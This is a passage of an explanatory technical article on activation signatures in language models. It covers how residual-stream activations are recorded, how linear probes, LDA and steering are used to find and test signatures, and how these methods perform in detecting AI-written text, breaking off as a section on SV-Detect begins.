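# Retrieving activation signatures from language models

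## What is an activation signature?

An activation signature is a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that regularly appears when a text has a particular property, such as a certain author or a correct answer. To predict the next word, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which researchers can record. If the lists for texts with the property differ consistently from the lists for texts without it, that difference is a signature, and researchers can use it to sort new texts with a fairly simple calculation.

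### From words to vectors

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up each identifier's vector, a list of *d* numbers fixed during training. This vector doesn't depend on context, so the token "bat" starts with the same vector in a text about baseball as in a text about caves.

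Context enters in the layers, of which a mid-sized model has around thirty. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that the vector for a given token after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

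as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. The usual name for this running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

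An activation is the vector of *d* numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The size of *d* can range from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and a *d* of 2,560, so a summary of 30 tokens produces about 2.6 million numbers in its residual stream. Each number rarely means much by itself. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore usually look for a direction, which is a vector in the same space, and score an activation by how far it points along that direction, or they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations while the model stays fixed.

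Authorship is the best-documented example. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had language models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They ran these summaries and the human-written ones through the same model, and a linear classifier on the averaged activations told the two groups apart. Correctness may also leave a signature. Ardoin and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple probes predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's final answer was wrong. The instructions behind a text could leave one too. Suppose an operator tells a model to recommend one brand of car in every reply. If the activations over those replies differ regularly from those over ordinary replies, and the difference also holds for replies not yet examined, it is a signature of the instruction.

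All three are correlations. A probe that finds authorship in the activations does not show that the model uses this information, or that the model could correctly name the author if asked.

### What the model keeps and what it recomputes

It is hard to say exactly where a model stores such a pattern, because the model permanently keeps only its weights, the numbers set by training. The weights are saved in a file and are the same for every text.

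During a conversation the software also keeps a key-value cache. For every past token, each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention layer) needs two vectors: a key, which helps to determine how much weight later tokens give to that token, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The software saves these vectors so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that keys and values are computed from the residual stream by fixed arithmetic, so the cache holds no information that the residual stream lacks. On Gemma 3 4B the cache takes up 136 KB per token, compared with 5 KB for one residual-stream vector, and reaches 103 MB after twenty turns of conversation. Software normally deletes the cache when the conversation ends. An operator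 can save it and load it again, but *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that exact reuse works only for a later text that begins with the same tokens.

Activations are even shorter-lived. The model discards them after use unless someone records them. Otherwise, anyone who wants them later has to run the text through the model again. So a signature is "stored" only in the sense that the text and the weights together determine it. Investigators save a direction or a trained probe, which they use to recognise the signature.

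*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how a model is initialized and trained, two different texts give different activations at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two texts gave the same activations. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at a single layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

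Activations are determined by the tokens and the weights, so a signature cannot contain a fact about a text's origin that leaves no trace in the tokens. A model is useful as a reader because its layers rearrange the information so that a probe as simple as a weighted sum can pick out what would be hard to find in the raw words. The proof does not guarantee that this will work for any particular property, because two activations may differ only in ways that a probe cannot use.

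### Generating a text and rereading it

When a model writes, it first processes the prompt in one pass and produces probabilities for the next token. The software draws a token, which is the only random step, the model computes that token's activations using the cache, and the cycle repeats. A researcher can later run the finished text through a model, called the reader model. Because every token is already fixed, a single forward pass yields one vector per token at each layer. Whether these vectors match the original ones depends on what the reader model receives and on what happened during the writing.

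If the same model is run again on the prompt and its answer, it produces the same activations as when it wrote the answer, apart from rounding. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that attention in models of this kind doesn't use later tokens, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. For example, the tenth token gets the same vector whether the model has just generated it or is processing it as part of a finished text.

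Rounding can change a model's output, though. Computers add numbers of limited precision, and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) generated answers to school mathematics problems with three open models, once with a cache and once without. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two versions differed in at least one token every time, even when the software always took the most probable token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the tokens matched. Qasim and colleagues, however, report identical output with and without the cache for six models. The results may differ because Qasim and colleagues used other models and generated only 30 tokens per run, compared with up to 128 for Chodavarapu and Xu, but this has not been confirmed.

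This matters less when the model only rereads a text. In both experiments the model was still writing, so one changed token could change everything after it. In a finished text the tokens are fixed, so only the numerical error remains. That error is usually small but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities Qwen3-8B gave tokens in the software that wrote a text with those in the software that reread it. The average gap was small, but for a few tokens the probabilities differed by a factor of nearly 2.7. The remedy is to use the same software for every text in a study. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scoring the same sequence twice on the same engine gave a difference of exactly zero.

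Often the prompt is unavailable, as when a teacher has a suspicious essay but not the request that produced it. The same reader model can still be run on the generated text alone, which Ardoin and colleagues call the prompt-agnostic setting. This changes the activations because each vector carries information from the tokens before it, and some of those tokens are now missing. If the word "baseball" appeared only in the prompt, for example, the answer alone may not make clear whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment.

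Geng, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in *RelayCaching*, while looking for ways to save computation between cooperating models. They had Mistral-7B write a summary, then compared the summary's cached keys and values with those for the same summary inside a different prompt. The two sets were broadly similar, with the largest differences in the middle layers and at a small number of tokens, some of them near the start of the summary. When the model read the summary without a prompt, the lengths of the value vectors differed substantially from those in the full prompt. Keys and values are computed from the residual stream, so the residual stream must have shifted too. Ardoin and colleagues also take their activations from the middle layers. A probe that works on texts read with their prompts therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for texts read without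 them.

**Steering** a model means adding a chosen vector to its activations while it generates text. At one layer, and for every token, the software replaces the activation $A$ with $A + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the chosen vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Given the same tokens, the layers below compute the same activations as they would without steering. The layers above work on the shifted vector and produce somewhat different probabilities, so the model sometimes picks a different word.

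The finished text contains only words, so when the unsteered model rereads it, nothing adds $\alpha v$ to the activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no text makes the unsteered model produce exactly the steered activations. This holds for random steering vectors as well as for those that researchers extract from the model. The set of possible texts is countable, and each text produces one point in a continuous space, so a shifted activation will almost never land on one of those points.

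The theorem concerns only exact matches, however, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close an ordinary text might come to one. Steering can therefore still leave a trace if it changes the choice of words enough that the model rereading the text computes activations shifted towards $v$. Ardoin and colleagues rely on this effect to plant signatures with random vectors.

### How researchers score a signature

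Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to measure how much activations "lean towards" a vector. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. A small cosine can mean more in a space with thousands of dimensions than in two. Two random vectors of 2,560 numbers typically have a cosine only about 0.02 away from zero, so a value of 0.1 can be a strong signal.

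A probe gives each text a score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Say two model-written texts (the positives) score 0.9 and 0.6, and two human-written ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The model-written text scores higher in three of the four model-human pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the authorship classifier of Ardoin and colleagues reached 99.99% with the prompt and 99.16% without it, a drop of less than one point.

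To decide which texts to flag, a detector needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. The threshold determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of negative examples that the detector wrongly flags. Ardoin and colleagues set their threshold to meet a target rate. Even at a low rate, many of the flagged texts can be false positives when positives are rare. For example, if a model wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, a detector that catches 95 of them with a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag 99 of the 9,900 essays written by people, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

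F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, and recall, the share of positives that the detector finds. It is low if either of them is low. In the essay example, precision is 0.49, recall is 0.95 and F1 is about 0.65. F1 also depends on the mix of texts, so a score means little unless that mix is known. On 100 model-written and 100 human essays, the same detector's F1 rises to 0.97.

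These figures mean little unless they come from held-out texts, which were not used to train the probe. With 2,560 numbers per text and only 1,000 texts, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe trained on random labels would be only 50% accurate on new texts. The split also matters, because the probe may score well by detecting which question was asked if answers to the same question are in both the training and test sets. For the steered texts, Ardoin and colleagues therefore split the data by prompt, using 70% of the prompts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

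### Access to the reader model

Every method of this kind needs access to the reader model's internals. A chat window or an ordinary programming interface returns words, sometimes with probabilities, but not activations. The investigator must run the model and record vectors from inside it, which in practice means having the weights or working for the company that has them. An outsider can do this with an open model but has to ask the developer of a closed one. The extra computation is modest. On a single workstation graphics card, Ardoin and colleagues took 21% as long to collect a text's activations afterwards as the model had taken to generate the text.

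## How is a signature located and computed?

An investigator with access to the reader model can compute a signature from two sets of texts, one with the property and one without it. The investigator records the activations for both sets, looks for a layer and token positions where they differ, combines each text's activations into one vector, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. To score a new text, the investigator computes its vector in the same way and applies the rule.

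### Building contrasting texts

The two sets should differ in the property and in as little else as possible, because a fitting method will use any difference that separates them. If all the model-written texts are about sport and all the human-written ones are about politics, the result may be a signature of sport. Ardoin and colleagues compared human and model summaries of the same articles, which kept the topic constant.

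Matching topics doesn't remove a confound that comes with the property itself. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a signature of truth in Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, using simple statements about which country a city is in. The model tends to give true statements of this kind a higher probability, so a probe could pick up probability instead of truth. To separate the two, they added negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a high probability, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave a statement was 0.85 for the plain statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. On the combined set, a direction that tracks only probability would therefore classify the plain statements mostly correctly and the negated ones mostly incorrectly.

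They also built a set of texts with no factual content, each ending in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable one. A probe trained on these texts shows how well probability alone would do.

### Choosing layers and token positions

To choose a layer, researchers usually run a sweep, in which they fit the same probe at every layer on the training texts, compare the AUROCs on separate validation texts, and evaluate the best layer once on the test texts. If they chose the layer on the test texts, the reported score would be too high on average, because it would be the highest of thirty or so noisy scores. Ardoin and colleagues describe only a training set (80%) and a test set (20%) for their authorship classifier, although they optimized the layer for each model. Even if they chose the layer on the test set, this can't have inflated their results much, because the AUROC varied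 by at most 1.2 points between layers, excluding the first.

A signature can also use all the layers. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) detects AI-written text by computing one direction and one score per layer, then combining the scores with a logistic regression. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, this reduces 32 vectors of 2,560 numbers each to 32 scores.

The best token position depends on the property. A statement is only true or false once it is complete, so Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the closing punctuation mark. When they used the last word instead, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected which word it was. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

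Authorship has no such decisive token, so Ardoin and colleagues average the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of all $n$ tokens:

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t.$$

Mean pooling averages the token vectors into one vector of the same size for every text, however long. If the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, averaging the vectors first gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores, since $v^\top \bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t v^\top a_t$. The token scores therefore show how much each token contributed, and Vishnyakov and Gaintseva use them to colour the words of a text. Averaging also dilutes strong signals that appear at only a few tokens. In a text of 500 tokens, a signal at one token is divided by 500. For steered texts, Ardoin and colleagues instead classify every token separately and take a majority vote.

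### Mean difference and linear discriminant analysis

The simplest signature is the difference between the class means. If $\mu_+$ is the average pooled activation of the training texts with the property and $\mu_-$ that of the texts without it, the direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

The division gives $v$ a length of 1. A new text's score is $v^\top \bar a$, or the cosine similarity if the activation's length shouldn't matter. This direction is the best choice when the variation among texts of the same class is Gaussian, equally large in every direction and the same in both classes. Activations rarely meet these conditions, because many of their coordinates rise and fall together.

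Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this into account:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among texts of the same class and which numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of noisy directions. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other rule ranks texts better.

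A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that texts without the property have an average activation of (0, 0) and texts with it (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The second number has the same distribution in both classes, so by itself it is no better than guessing. For Gaussian classes, the AUROC along a direction $w$ is

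$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The numerator is the gap between the class averages along $w$, and $w^\top \Sigma\, w$ is the variance of the scores within a class. The factor of 2 is there because AUROC compares two texts, each with its own noise.

Along the mean difference (1, 0), the gap and the variance are both 1, so the AUROC is $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%. LDA gives $\Sigma^{-1}(1, 0) = (5.26, -4.74)$, which points the same way as (1, −0.9). Along (1, −0.9), the gap is still 1, but the variance is $1 - 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the AUROC rises to $\Phi(1.62)$, or 95%.

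The second number helps us estimate the noise in the first, because the two share most of their noise. For example, a text at (1.5, 1.6) seems to have the property if we look only at its first number. But its second number is 1.6, so noise has probably raised the first by about 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. Subtracting that leaves 0.06, which is close to the average for texts without the property.

LDA needs a good estimate of $\Sigma$, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Ardoin and colleagues had roughly 13,000 training texts. Some directions will show too little variation by chance, and the inverse then gives them far too much weight. Ardoin and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the measured covariance $S$ with

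$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\, s\, I,$$

where $s$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method estimates from the data. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary LDA, and with $\lambda = 1$ it gives the mean difference.

Shrinkage also protects against changes in the noise. The table shows the AUROC for the example above, first on texts like the training texts and then on new texts whose two numbers no longer correlate.

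| Direction | Correlation still 0.9 | Correlation now 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 76% | 76% |
| LDA with $\lambda = 0.5$, (1, −0.45) | 87% | 74% |
| LDA without shrinkage, (1, −0.9) | 95% | 70% |

### Other ways to fit a signature

Logistic regression models the probability of the property directly:

$$P(\text{property} \mid \bar a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top \bar a + b)}}.$$

Logistic regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. It assumes that the log odds change linearly with the activation, but not that the classes are Gaussian. If a linear boundary separates the training texts perfectly and there is no penalty, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the texts closest to it. Marks and Tegmark object that logistic regression can miss the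 direction along which the model represents truth. If a second feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. LDA makes a similar correction in the example above. The correction is useful for classifying texts, but a problem for anyone who wants to know which direction the model itself uses.

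When the texts come in pairs, the investigator can instead use the differences $d_i = \bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}$, which cancel much of what the two texts share. The first principal component is the unit vector $u$ that maximizes $\sum_i (u^\top d_i)^2$. This finds the signature only if the property is the largest source of variation among the differences. Standard principal component analysis software, however, first subtracts the average difference, which removes the shift that all the pairs have in common. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so the investigator needs labels to determine which direction corresponds to having the property.

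A signature may also consist of several directions. If the differences form the rows of a matrix $D$ with singular value decomposition $D = U S V^\top$, the columns of $V$ are these directions in order of importance. The first $k$ columns, $V_k$, span the $k$-dimensional subspace that captures the most of the differences. Each text then gets $k$ scores, $V_k^\top \bar a$, which a small classifier combines. The investigator chooses $k$ using validation data.

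Vishnyakov and Gaintseva build a subspace differently, by fitting separate directions for texts that a model had generated, polished or rewritten. They then use a QR decomposition to turn the three into perpendicular directions that span the same space. On one benchmark, the AUROC for polished texts rose from 91.1% to 95.1%, but the training set also grew from 500 to 800 pairs, so the extra directions may not account for the whole gain.

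A small neural network can learn curved boundaries as well. To tell differently steered versions of a model apart, Ardoin and colleagues use two hidden layers of 32 units:

$$z_1 = g(W_1 a + b_1), \quad z_2 = g(W_2 z_1 + b_2), \quad p = \text{softmax}(W_3 z_2 + b_3).$$

The function $g$ is a simple nonlinearity, and softmax turns the final numbers into one probability per version. For Llama-3.1-8B and two versions, the network has about 132,000 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. The network makes few assumptions about the shape of the classes but can more easily fit accidental patterns in the training data. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva replaced the final logistic regression in their detector with boosted decision trees, which are more flexible, the detector remained competitive on familiar kinds of text but did worse on new ones.

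They also compared three kinds of direction on a large English benchmark of human- and machine-written texts. The development set came from the same collection as the training texts, while the test set was separate.

| Direction | GPT-Neo-2.7B, development | GPT-Neo-2.7B, test | Llama-2-7B, development | Llama-2-7B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 86.5% | 86.0% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| First principal component | 74.0% | 75.1% | 86.4% | 79.6% |
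| Logistic regression | 97.5% | 86.6% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

Logistic regression has a clear lead on the development set, but most of that lead disappears on the test set, as one would expect if the method relied partly on patterns in the noise that the test texts didn't share. However, when Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained on one domain, such as scientific abstracts, and tested on another, logistic regression was the most reliable, and the other two methods came close to guessing in the worst cases. A mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two training sets, including accidental differences, and it can't reduce the weight of the noisy ones. So neither method is safer in general, and researchers have to compare them on texts like those they want to classify.

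### Removing a nuisance direction

Sometimes the investigator knows what the unwanted variation is, for example topic or length. One can then fit a direction for the nuisance and remove it from every activation before fitting the signature. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write an activation as a multiple of one direction plus a remainder at right angles to it. Projection keeps only the remainder. For a nuisance direction $u$ of length 1,

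$$a' = a - (u^\top a)\,u,$$

and for several perpendicular directions in the columns of a matrix $U$, $a' = a - UU^\top a$.

In the two-dimensional example, most of the noise lies along the diagonal (1, 1) because the two numbers rise and fall together. Removing that diagonal leaves only the direction (1, −1). Along this direction, the gap is 1, the variance is 0.2 and the AUROC is 94%, almost as good as LDA. The projection also shortens the mean difference from 1 to about 0.71, because part of the signature lay along the diagonal. If the signature lay entirely along the diagonal, the projection would remove all of it.

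It is best to estimate $u$ from texts of a single class, such as long and short human texts, so that $u$ doesn't also capture the property. Projection removes only the components along the chosen directions at that layer, so a nonlinear classifier or a probe at another layer may still detect the nuisance.

### Sets of neurons and learned features

A direction usually gives some weight to every number in the activation, which makes it hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore describe a signature as a set of units that are active together. Single numbers in the residual stream are poor units because its axes are arbitrary. Feed-forward networks apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, so their internal axes aren't arbitrary, and each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron.

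In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons Llama-3.1-8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used the outputs of the feed-forward networks, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed.

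Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, turn such a set into a detector. They collect the activations at every occurrence of a concept, such as the word "cheese", and keep the neurons that always stay within a fixed tolerance of their average. If $C$ is this set and $\bar h_C$ its average activity, a new activation $h$ counts as an instance of the concept when

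$$\frac{\lVert h_C - \bar h_C \rVert^2}{d} \le \Delta,$$

where $d$ is the total number of neurons and $\Delta$ is the largest distance among the training examples. They try 40 tolerances and keep the one that best balances true and false positives on the training data. A single unusual example can make $\Delta$ too large, and as Wu and colleagues note, averaging works less well if the network represents the concept differently in different contexts.

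Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting an activation $a$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero:

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat a$ resemble $a$ while keeping few features active. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers can often name the feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The signature is a list of features that are more active in one set of texts than in the other. The list can reveal a difference that nobody thought to look for, whereas training a probe requires labels for the property.

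The reconstruction is never perfect, and the error may contain part of the signature. Arora and colleagues list two other problems. In splitting, the autoencoder divides one concept among several features. In absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on "dog" because there is a separate feature for dogs. Retraining the autoencoder can also produce a different set of features.

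*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that how accurately a sparse autoencoder detects a concept can depend heavily on how its feature is chosen. The paper tests detectors for 500 concepts on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The sparse autoencoder reached an average AUROC of 75.5% when the benchmark had assigned one feature to each concept in advance, and 91.1% when researchers used labels to pick the best of about 16,000 features for each concept.

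The paper's own method does not use a trained dictionary. It processes a stream of activations and starts a new region whenever an activation is too far from every stored example. It reached 88.1% with about a thousandth of the computation, although its regions depend partly on the order in which the activations arrive.

### Why linear readouts often work, and what they prove

A weighted sum can read a surprising amount from a network with dozens of nonlinear layers. Saurez and colleagues attribute this to the linear steps through which the parts of a model communicate. Attention uses fixed matrices to copy information out of the residual stream, and another fixed matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. A feature that these steps pass on must lie in the same directions in every context, so "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should shift the activation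 in a similar way.

To test this, they trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its usual linear output with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. Linear structure is therefore not inevitable, and the type of output layer seems to affect whether it appears.

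The theorem behind this explanation covers only features that a linear step can read. It doesn't show that authorship or correctness must be linearly readable. Feed-forward networks also read the residual stream, and because they are nonlinear, they could use information in a form that no linear probe detects.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) raise the opposite problem, that a linear probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. They prove that a linear readout can recover almost any smooth property from a large enough set of random nonlinear features. In a simulation, they passed two hidden numbers through an untrained network. With about 100 features, a linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network.

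They propose three stricter tests. The first reverses the probe and measures how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. In the simulation with 1,024 features, the property explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network and 99% in one they trained with a penalty on large weights. The second checks whether the leading principal components of the activations are linear functions of the property. The third trains the probe under one condition and applies it under another. Six pretrained vision models fell between the two extremes on these tests.

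Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, and their standard may be too strict for signatures. They ask whether the chosen properties account for most of the variation in the activations. Authorship could hardly account for most of it in a language model, whose activations also have to represent topic, grammar and the likely next word. A signature can be linear and still explain very little of the variation. Their objection still shows that high accuracy alone is weak evidence that training produced a linear representation. One useful control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the reader model. If the probe is equally accurate there, its accuracy is little evidence of what the model has learned.

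### Testing whether the model uses the pattern

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses the activation pattern, researchers have to change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

Patching means replacing an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They also ran a version with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and saved its activations. They then repeated the Chicago run many times, each time swapping in the saved activation at one layer and one token position, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The swap had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the last token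 of the prompt. The activations at the name probably just identify the city, and those at the last token already contain the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in the activations at the end of the statement.

Steering tests a direction instead of a position. Marks and Tegmark report that steering made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The mean difference influenced the output more than the directions from other probes did, although it was no better at classifying statements. Steering experiments need a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely produces activations that no text could produce exactly. An effect therefore shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it relies on the direction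 when it processes ordinary text.

Ablation removes the pattern. For a direction, researchers can apply the projection formula above while the model is running. For neurons, Arora and colleagues replace each activation with its average over many texts, since setting it to zero could create a state that the model never normally enters. They then compare how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. If $m$ is this preference, the faithfulness of a set of neurons $C$ is

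$$\frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ intact}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the set is enough to produce the behaviour. To check that nothing important is missing, researchers also ablate the set and leave the rest intact, which should reduce the ratio to 0. The second check matters because a model may hold the same information in several places. Ablating only one of them may not change the output, even though the model normally uses that one.

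For ordinary, unsteered text, Ardoin and colleagues measured only whether authorship is decodable. That is enough for a detector, which needs only a reliable correlation. To claim that a model uses the signature when asked who wrote a text, researchers would have to change the signature and show that the model's answer changes too.

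## Do activations separate a model's text from human writing?

Activations separate a model's text from human writing almost perfectly when the new texts resemble those used to fit the signature. On unfamiliar kinds of text, results vary widely and depend on how the detector reads the activations.

### Short summaries of news articles

For an experiment presented at ICML 2026, Ardoin and colleagues took 8,192 BBC articles of up to 2,048 characters, each with a human summary. Ministral-3-8B and three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters then summarized every article. The researchers asked the models for one sentence if possible, in a neutral, journalistic tone and within a given word range. They chose very short summaries because covering the main event in one or two sentences leaves a writer little room for style, so two summaries of the same article will share many words.

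Each model then served as the reader model for its own summaries and the human ones. Ardoin and colleagues averaged the activations for each text, fitted an LDA classifier and compared its AUROC with that of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, with prompt | 99.82% | 99.96% | 99.99% | 100% |
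| Perplexity, with prompt | 97.07% | 99.43% | 99.19% | 99.71% |
| Activations, without prompt | 98.58% | 99.03% | 99.16% | 99.99% |
| Perplexity, without prompt | 52.27% | 47.49% | 47.86% | 32.33% |

With the prompt, perplexity separates a model's text from human writing almost as well as the activations do. Without it, perplexity is no better than guessing for the Llama models, while the activations lose at most about one point.

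### Why perplexity needs the prompt

For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model usually gives its own summary a lower perplexity than a human one, because it drew the words of its own summary from these same probabilities.

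Comparing perplexities breaks down when the article is missing from the prompt, because names and figures become hard to predict no matter who wrote the summary. Suppose a model's summary has 25 tokens, five of which are names or figures, and a human summary of the same length has only three. The model gives ordinary words a probability of 0.5 in its own summary and 0.3 in the human one. With the article in the prompt, it also gives each name or figure a probability of 0.5. The perplexity is then 2.0 for the model's summary and 3.1 for the human one, so the ranking is correct. Without the article, the probability of each name or figure might fall to 0.001. The perplexities then rise to 6.9 and 6.6, and the human summary looks more like the model's own work because it contains fewer names and figures.

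Ministral-3-8B's AUROC of 32% means the human summary had the lower perplexity in about two thirds of comparisons. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen some of the BBC texts in training.

Perplexity combines everything surprising about a text into one number. An activation has thousands of numbers, so a classifier can learn to give little weight to the directions that vary with names and topics, and more to those that vary with authorship.

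### What the classifier could be using

The signature appears throughout the layers. Layers near the middle separated the texts best, such as layer 15 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B without the prompt. The first layer was the weakest in all three Llama models, but its AUROC without the prompt was still about 97%. In the first layer, a token's vector mostly reflects the token itself, so the average over a summary is close to a record of which words the summary contains. Word choice alone therefore seems to account for most of the signature.

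Length is an obvious confound, since the human summaries averaged 25.7 tokens, compared with 27.1 for Llama-3.2-1B, 31.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 44.0 for Ministral-3-8B. If the lengths were normally distributed with the standard deviations that Ardoin and colleagues report, length alone would give an AUROC of about 91% for Ministral-3-8B, 70% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for Llama-3.2-1B. Length could therefore help a lot in separating Ministral-3-8B's summaries from human ones, but it can't explain the 98.58% for Llama-3.2-1B.

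In a stricter test, Ardoin and colleagues converted all summaries to lowercase, removed the punctuation and kept only the 10% of human-model pairs closest in length, which differed by fewer than 22 characters. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every news category, so the classifier doesn't depend on capital letters, punctuation or length.

The classifier may partly be detecting the BBC's house style, since all the human summaries come from the BBC and all the machine summaries come from one set of instructions. It also flagged most summaries by other models, so some of the signature is common to several models. Because the only baseline was perplexity, we don't know whether a classifier trained on word counts would have done as well. The high AUROC at the first layer suggests it might have come close.

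### SV-Detect on longer and more varied texts

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested their detector, SV-Detect, on a much wider range of texts. It takes only the finished text as input, not the prompt. For each layer, it computes a score, the cosine similarity between the text's average activation and a direction from a logistic regression. A second logistic regression combines these scores. The main experiments use GPT-Neo-2.7B as the reader model.

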